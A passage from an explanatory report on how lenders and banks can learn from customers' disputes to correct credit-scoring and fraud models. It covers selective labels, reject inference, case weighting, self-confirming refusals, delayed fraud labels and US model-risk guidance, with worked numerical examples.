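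| The software treats settled debts as unpaid | The lender corrects the rule | Reduce the penalty for every debt, settled or not |
| Applicants just below the cut-off would be profitable | The lender lowers the cut-off | Estimate their risk more precisely and still refuse them |
| The model misjudges a type of customer whose data are correct | The lender retrains, perhaps with a new input | Fix the fault, if the data include enough of these customers |

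In the earlier example of 1,000 disputes, 40 revealed a fault in the lender's own system. If 30 of these came from the rule about settled debts and four from a badly set cut-off, only six disputes in 1,000 would give the lender a reason to retrain.

The cut-off is a business choice, separate from the model. Suppose a lender earns £100 in interest on a £1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses £600 if she defaults. Ignoring other costs, the lender breaks even when the chance of default is about 14%, because 14% of £600 roughly equals 86% of £100. If it rejects everyone with a risk above 8%, it turns away profitable customers, and a more accurate model with the same cut-off would reject much the same people.

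A firm can also leave the model unchanged and add rules on top of it. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) uses a large language model to add such rules to a fraud model. If a rule causes trouble, the firm can remove it more easily than it could remove something the model has learnt. The rules raise alerts but never block a payment by themselves, and the paper recommends that firms keep human review and a way to appeal.

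### Why 500 corrections barely move a model

Suppose a credit model is trained on a million past loans. Of these, 50,000 went to people with a debt in collection, and 30% of those borrowers defaulted. The lender adds 500 cases from successful disputes, all involving borrowers who had a debt in collection and later repaid their loans. The group's default rate falls from 30% to 29.7% (15,000 ÷ 50,500), so the retrained model will penalise a debt in collection almost as heavily as before.

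The same 500 cases would matter more if they had something unusual in common. Suppose only 1,000 of the million borrowers had settled a debt for less than the full amount, and 200 of them defaulted. Adding 500 people with settled debts who repaid would lower that group's default rate from 20% to about 13%. The model can learn this only if its data distinguish settled debts from unpaid ones.

Joan's original record should not be among the 500. The lender should first remove the false debt. She then becomes an ordinary borrower with a score of 535, and the model already has many examples of such borrowers.

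### The steps of retraining

If the fault really is in the model, the lender can proceed as follows.

1. Choose the label. The reviewer's finding is available within weeks, while the later outcome, such as whether the customer repaid, may take a year or more.
2. Keep upheld disputes as well as overturned ones. A model that saw only successful disputes would learn that anyone who resembles a disputing customer deserved a loan.
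3. Weight the cases, so that customers who rarely dispute count for more.
4. Train the new model on these cases together with the ordinary loan records.
5. Test it on the random audit sample, which the lender has kept out of the training data.
6. Run it beside the old model for a few weeks. Both score every application, but only the old one decides.
7. Release it under a new version number, with a quick way to go back.
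8. A month later, run the look-back query on new decisions to check whether the original fault has returned.

For a credit model, whether the borrower later repays is usually a better label than the reviewer's finding. A reviewer can establish that a debt isn't Joan's, but only her repayments show whether she was a good risk. Fraud cases often have no such later outcome, so the reviewer's finding may be the best label the bank can get.

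*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines experts' decisions and observed outcomes into labels for training a model. In simulations modelled partly on a child maltreatment hotline, these labels produced the best predictions in every case except the one the paper identifies as the method's failure mode. A lender should be careful with this approach, because reviewers who agree may all be making the same mistake.

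The lender also has to know exactly what each reviewer changed. *AI Appeals Processor* (2026) describes a system that sorts citizens' appeals to government services and learns from the employees who check its work. Its developers found it most useful to log every field before and after an employee reviewed it. They needed that log to separate corrections from routine confirmations.

Testing a new model only on disputed cases would give a wrong estimate of the share of errors it fixes, even if the labels were perfect. In the earlier example of two groups of refused applicants, disputes uncovered 400 wrong refusals in group A and 100 in group B. Suppose a new model fixes 300 of group A's disputed errors and none of group B's errors. It removes 60% of the errors in the dispute records. But the estimated totals from the audit were 1,576 errors in group A and 2,844 in group B. If the model also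 fixes 75% of group A's undisputed errors, it removes only about 27% of all errors.

A model that approved everybody would pass an audit of refusals, so the lender must also try the new model on past loans with known outcomes to see how many bad loans it would add.

Running the old and new models in parallel shows which applicants the change would affect. If the models disagree about 600 of 20,000 applications, an employee can review a random sample of 100 of those. The employee should pay most attention to applicants whom the old model approves and the new one refuses, since the repair could harm them.

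### Giving rare cases more weight

A model learns by adjusting itself until its total error on past cases is as small as possible. With weights, the total becomes:

weighted loss = Σ wᵢ × (error on case i), where wᵢ = 1 ÷ (chance that case i received a label)

A case that had a one-in-four chance of getting a label stands for four similar cases, so it counts four times.

Suppose the lender with the two groups wants a model to predict which refusals are wrong, so that the lender can have them reviewed. A wrong refusal had a 25.4% chance of being discovered through a dispute in group A, but only a 3.5% chance in group B. The lender can calculate these chances because it has the audit.

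| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals found through disputes | 400 | 100 |
| Estimated wrong refusals in total | 1,576 | 2,844 |
| Weight of each | 3.9 | 28.4 |
| Refusals upheld after disputes | 600 | 900 |
| Estimated sound refusals in total | 48,424 | 47,156 |
| Weight of each | 80.7 | 52.4 |

Weighting the cases raises group B's share of the wrong refusals that the model learns from to 64%, up from 20%, which matches the audit. The upheld cases need their own weights because sound refusals reach the dispute team even less often than wrong ones do. Without those weights, the model would greatly overestimate how often refusals are wrong.

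Large weights make the result unstable. If a reviewer mislabels one of group B's 100 cases, the error counts 28 times. A common way to measure this effect is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of their squares. For the 500 wrong refusals, this gives about 224, so the weighted cases carry roughly as much information as 224 equally weighted ones. The weights are also uncertain. The audit put group B's total between 1,860 and 3,830, so its weight could be anywhere from 19 to 38.

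The lender can cap the weights. With a cap of 10, group B's share of the wrong refusals would be 39%, which is still too low, but a single mistake would do less damage. Collecting more labels from group B, for example by auditing more of its refusals, would help more than any change to the formula.

Weighting can't help with customers who had no chance of receiving a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it is rarely reasonable to assume everyone had some chance, because people who are easy for decision-makers to turn away never appear in the labelled data. If nobody who speaks only Bengali has ever completed the dispute form, the lender has no cases from that group to weight more heavily.

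### What refused applicants would have done

Lenders learn whether the people they approved repaid, but not whether the people they refused would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system that people want to improve. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant to find out whether he will return to court.

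The gap does more harm when decision-makers used information that nobody recorded. Suppose a lender's employees approve 50 people without an income because they have large severance payments, and refuse everyone else who has no income. Nearly all 50 repay. A model trained on these loans would predict that people without an income almost always repay. Weighting would make this worse, because the lender approved so few people without an income that each would count heavily.

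*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading tests. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give a single estimate of a model's performance only by assuming that the recorded data explain who received a label and that everyone had some chance of receiving one. When the decision-maker knew more than the data show, the paper gives a range of possible values, and only for certain measures of error. The best protection is for reviewers to record the fact that changed their minds, so that it can become an input to the model.

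The bail study addressed the problem of missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges, and a lender could do the same with its analysts. Suppose it randomly assigns similar groups of 100 applications to two analysts, and the lenient one approves 80 while the strict one approves 60. The model ranks the lenient analyst's 80 borrowers by risk and drops the riskiest 20. The lender then compares defaults among the remaining 60 with defaults among the strict analyst's 60. It knows the outcomes of all these loans, but it learns nothing about applicants whom both analysts would refuse.

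Credit modellers more often fill the gap by guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test such guesses unusually well because Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of these 1,967 borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way.

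The researchers trained models on 39,579 accepted borrowers, treated the 18,047 refused applicants in different ways, and tested each model on the random sample. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The last column gives the average share of bad borrowers among those accepted if the lender took only the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

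| Treatment of refused applicants | Ranking score | Bad borrowers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them with a model trained on accepted borrowers | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the whole population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only a carefully chosen few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

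The researchers developed the last method themselves. It first excludes the refused applicants least like accepted borrowers, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those most like accepted borrowers, because they would add little. A simple model then labels the cases it is most confident about, marking more of them as bad than as good. A more powerful model learns from the enlarged set, and the process repeats until the results stop improving.

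Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from better training is modest, and they found a larger gain from better testing. In a simulation, a test on accepted borrowers alone predicted that about 1% of new borrowers would be bad, when the true figure was about 21%. Their alternative randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome based on the risk the old model gave her, measures the new model's performance, and averages the results over many repetitions. They estimate that better testing could raise a lender's return by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents for better training.

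These results come from one lender's small loans, and three of the five authors worked at Monedo during the research. The methods also require the lender to keep data about people it refused, which raises privacy questions that the authors acknowledge.

### Approving some refused applicants at random

A lender can replace the guesses with facts by doing what Monedo did. Suppose it lends £1,000 to each of 1,000 applicants whom its model would refuse. If 15% default and the lender loses 60% of each of those loans, it loses 150 × £600 = £90,000. If the other 850 borrowers each pay £100 in interest, it earns £85,000, leaving a net loss of £5,000 plus running costs. In return, it learns the default rate among these applicants to within about two percentage points.

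The cost depends on who the refused applicants are. If 66% of them defaulted, the loss before interest would be £396,000. The lender could reduce this loss by offering smaller loans or by choosing more people from just below the cut-off. For example, it could approve 1 in 10 applicants who score from 500 to 529 and 1 in 50 who score below 500. Because the lender sets these probabilities, it knows that the correct weights are 10 and 50.

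Random approval can also harm borrowers, because someone who defaults on an experimental loan ends up with a debt and a worse credit file. The lender should exclude anyone who clearly can't afford the repayments, although it will then never learn whether they would have repaid. Some of those excluded may be people like Joan, whose files contain someone else's debts, and correcting their records is safer than giving them experimental loans.

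### When wrong refusals confirm themselves

Suppose 1,000 customers dispute refusals that were wrong, and reviewers correct 300 of them. The other 700 are recorded as confirmed refusals. If the lender uses the reviewers' findings as training labels, 70% of these customers are wrongly labelled as people it was right to refuse. Those labels also appear more reliable than the original decisions, because a person has checked each case.

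A model trained on these records will tend to refuse similar customers again, and it will score well when tested against the same records. If the lender tests two new models on the 1,000 cases, one that refuses everyone will agree with 70% of the labels, while a perfect model, which approves everyone, will agree with only 30%. Based on these scores, the lender would release the worse model, and its reviewers would then see even more refusals that match past practice.

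On Monedo's data, labelling every refused applicant as bad produced by far the worst ranking score in the table, because some of those applicants would have repaid.

This circular reasoning can be harder to spot when no one labels the refusals directly. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, trained a model on approved applicants and used it to score 264 refused ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, and the paper took this as a sign that the refusals reflected real credit risk. That may be true, but nobody knows whether the 264 would have repaid. The model's agreement with the lender's decisions is only weak evidence that those decisions were right.

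A system can repeat old mistakes even if it is never retrained on them. Some firms give a language model similar past cases to consult when it decides a new one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found in experiments that the recorded outcomes of closely matching cases shifted new decisions by about 43 percentage points, compared with nine points when the past cases came from a different request. The researchers then had another model decide each past case again from its facts, and replaced the stored outcome with the new one. When they had reversed a quarter of the outcomes at random, this check reduced the resulting shift by an estimated 31% to 50%. They had aimed for at least 70%, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no reduction.

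A lender can weaken the circle by recording how well the evidence supports each upheld decision. If the furnisher's signed contract proves that a debt is the customer's, "refusal correct" is a fair label. If the reviewer found no reason to change the decision, the lender should mark the case as unresolved and leave it out of the training data. Suppose reviewers relied on misleading documents in 100 of the 700 cases and found nothing decisive in the other 600. The lender would then train on 300 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, so 75% of the labels would be right instead of 30%.

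The number of checks behind a decision may help to identify weak labels. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analysed 27 e-commerce appeals, of which reviewers overturned 19. The overturned cases involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the other eight. The paper concludes that successful appeals need deeper investigation. Some of the other eight might also have succeeded with further investigation, but the sample is too small to tell.

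The reviewers' skill also matters. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for learning from doctors who override medical software, recommends tracking override rates separately for more and less skilled users. Frequent overrides by skilled users suggest a problem with the software, while frequent overrides by less skilled users may mean those users need training. A bank could plant errors to measure each review team's skill, then test whether labels from the more accurate teams produce a better model.

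### Fraud models

Fraud labels arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working system, where operators had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. A bank that retrained its model every night and treated the day's unreported payments as genuine would mislabel the fraud on about 70% of newly compromised cards.

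Waiting is also risky because criminals change their methods. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a "blind period" between a decision and its label, when a firm has no reliable evidence of how well its model is working. Regulated firms then need more time to check and install a new version. During these delays, criminals can adapt while keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones.

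The cases that fraud teams investigate also differ from ordinary payments. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million online card payments by Europeans, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the system they describe, a model ranks payments by risk, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious ones. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. These calls provide labels only for payments that the model had already flagged. Labels for the rest depend on customers reporting fraud. After a fixed period the system labels every unreported payment as genuine, so a £9 fraud that a customer overlooks on her statement enters the training data as a genuine payment.

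The researchers trained one model on the investigated alerts and another on the late labels, then averaged their predictions. The top alerts from the averaged predictions contained more real fraud than those from a single model trained on both sets of labels. The model trained only on alerts was good at picking out the most suspicious payments but ranked ordinary ones badly.

They also tried weighting the alerts by how likely they were to be investigated, but this made the results worse. Investigators were more likely to check payments that looked riskier, so the formula gave the least weight to the cases most like fraud. Weighting did work when the researchers drew labelled cases at random from payments above €500. A bank could obtain such cases by having investigators check a few random payments each day, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore these requests because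 random checks take time away from suspicious payments.

In this system, the model learns only from payments that pass the fixed blocking rules. If a bad rule blocks thousands of honest payments, none of them appear in the training data, and a customer's dispute may be the only sign of the mistake. A bad rule is quicker to fix than the model, though, because investigators can remove a rule themselves but can change the model only by supplying labels for its next training.

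Criminals can exploit disputes too. In the earlier example, 235 innocent customers and 36 fraudsters disputed a freeze. Suppose the bank clears anyone who sends a payslip, and 90% of the innocent customers and 60% of the fraudsters send one. The bank will label about 233 people as innocent, about 22 of them wrongly. If it clears only customers whose employer confirms the payslip, it can expect about one wrong label, using the rates from that example.

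A gang could exploit retraining by sending many small payments through accounts it controls, disputing every block with forged documents, and waiting for the bank to retrain the model. The model would learn that the pattern is safe, and the gang could then send a large payment. To prevent this, the bank can train only on disputes that independent evidence has settled, wait a few months for late fraud reports, and limit how many labels can come from one employer, device or address. It should still release an innocent customer's money immediately, since it can do so before using her case for training.

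### What American supervisors expect before release

In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that banks generally validate a model before its first use. Validation consists of examining whether the design makes sense, comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it after release. If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before finishing validation, the bank should tell those affected inside the organisation about the model's limitations and consider controls, such as restricting its use.

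The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning review by independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed. So a retrained model's developers shouldn't be the only people who decide that it is ready. Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the vendor won't disclose the code. The guidance mentions feedback from a model's users as a source of improvements, but sets no procedure for learning from customers' disputes.

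This guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

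The scope leaves out some systems that harm customers. It excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, so a fraud filter made of a few fixed conditions might not be covered. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the OCC says supervisors plan to ask banks for information about their use of both.

### Evidence from working systems

There seems to be no published case of a bank or credit bureau retraining a model on customers' disputes and then measuring fewer wrong decisions. Firms may do this without publishing the results, since they have little reason to reveal their mistakes or help criminals understand their filters.

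Dal Pozzolo and colleagues come closest to testing whether disputes can improve a model, because their models learnt partly from real cardholders' reports. But those cardholders were reporting frauds that the system had missed. The study measured how well the models caught fraud and did not test whether disputes by wrongly blocked customers could reduce false positives.

The government appeals system did learn from corrections in daily use. After several rounds of retraining, employees checked a sample of its classifications and judged more than 95% correct. They could see the system's answers while checking, which may have made them too willing to agree. The figure also doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. About half of the remaining errors involved two categories that overlap in law. The developers expect finer categories and allowing multiple labels per appeal to improve the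 system more than a larger model would.

A lender could run a more direct test by training two versions of its model, one with the dispute cases and one without, and comparing them on the same audit sample. The sample would need to be large, because an audit of 1,000 refusals with 40 errors could easily miss an improvement that corrected only two or three.
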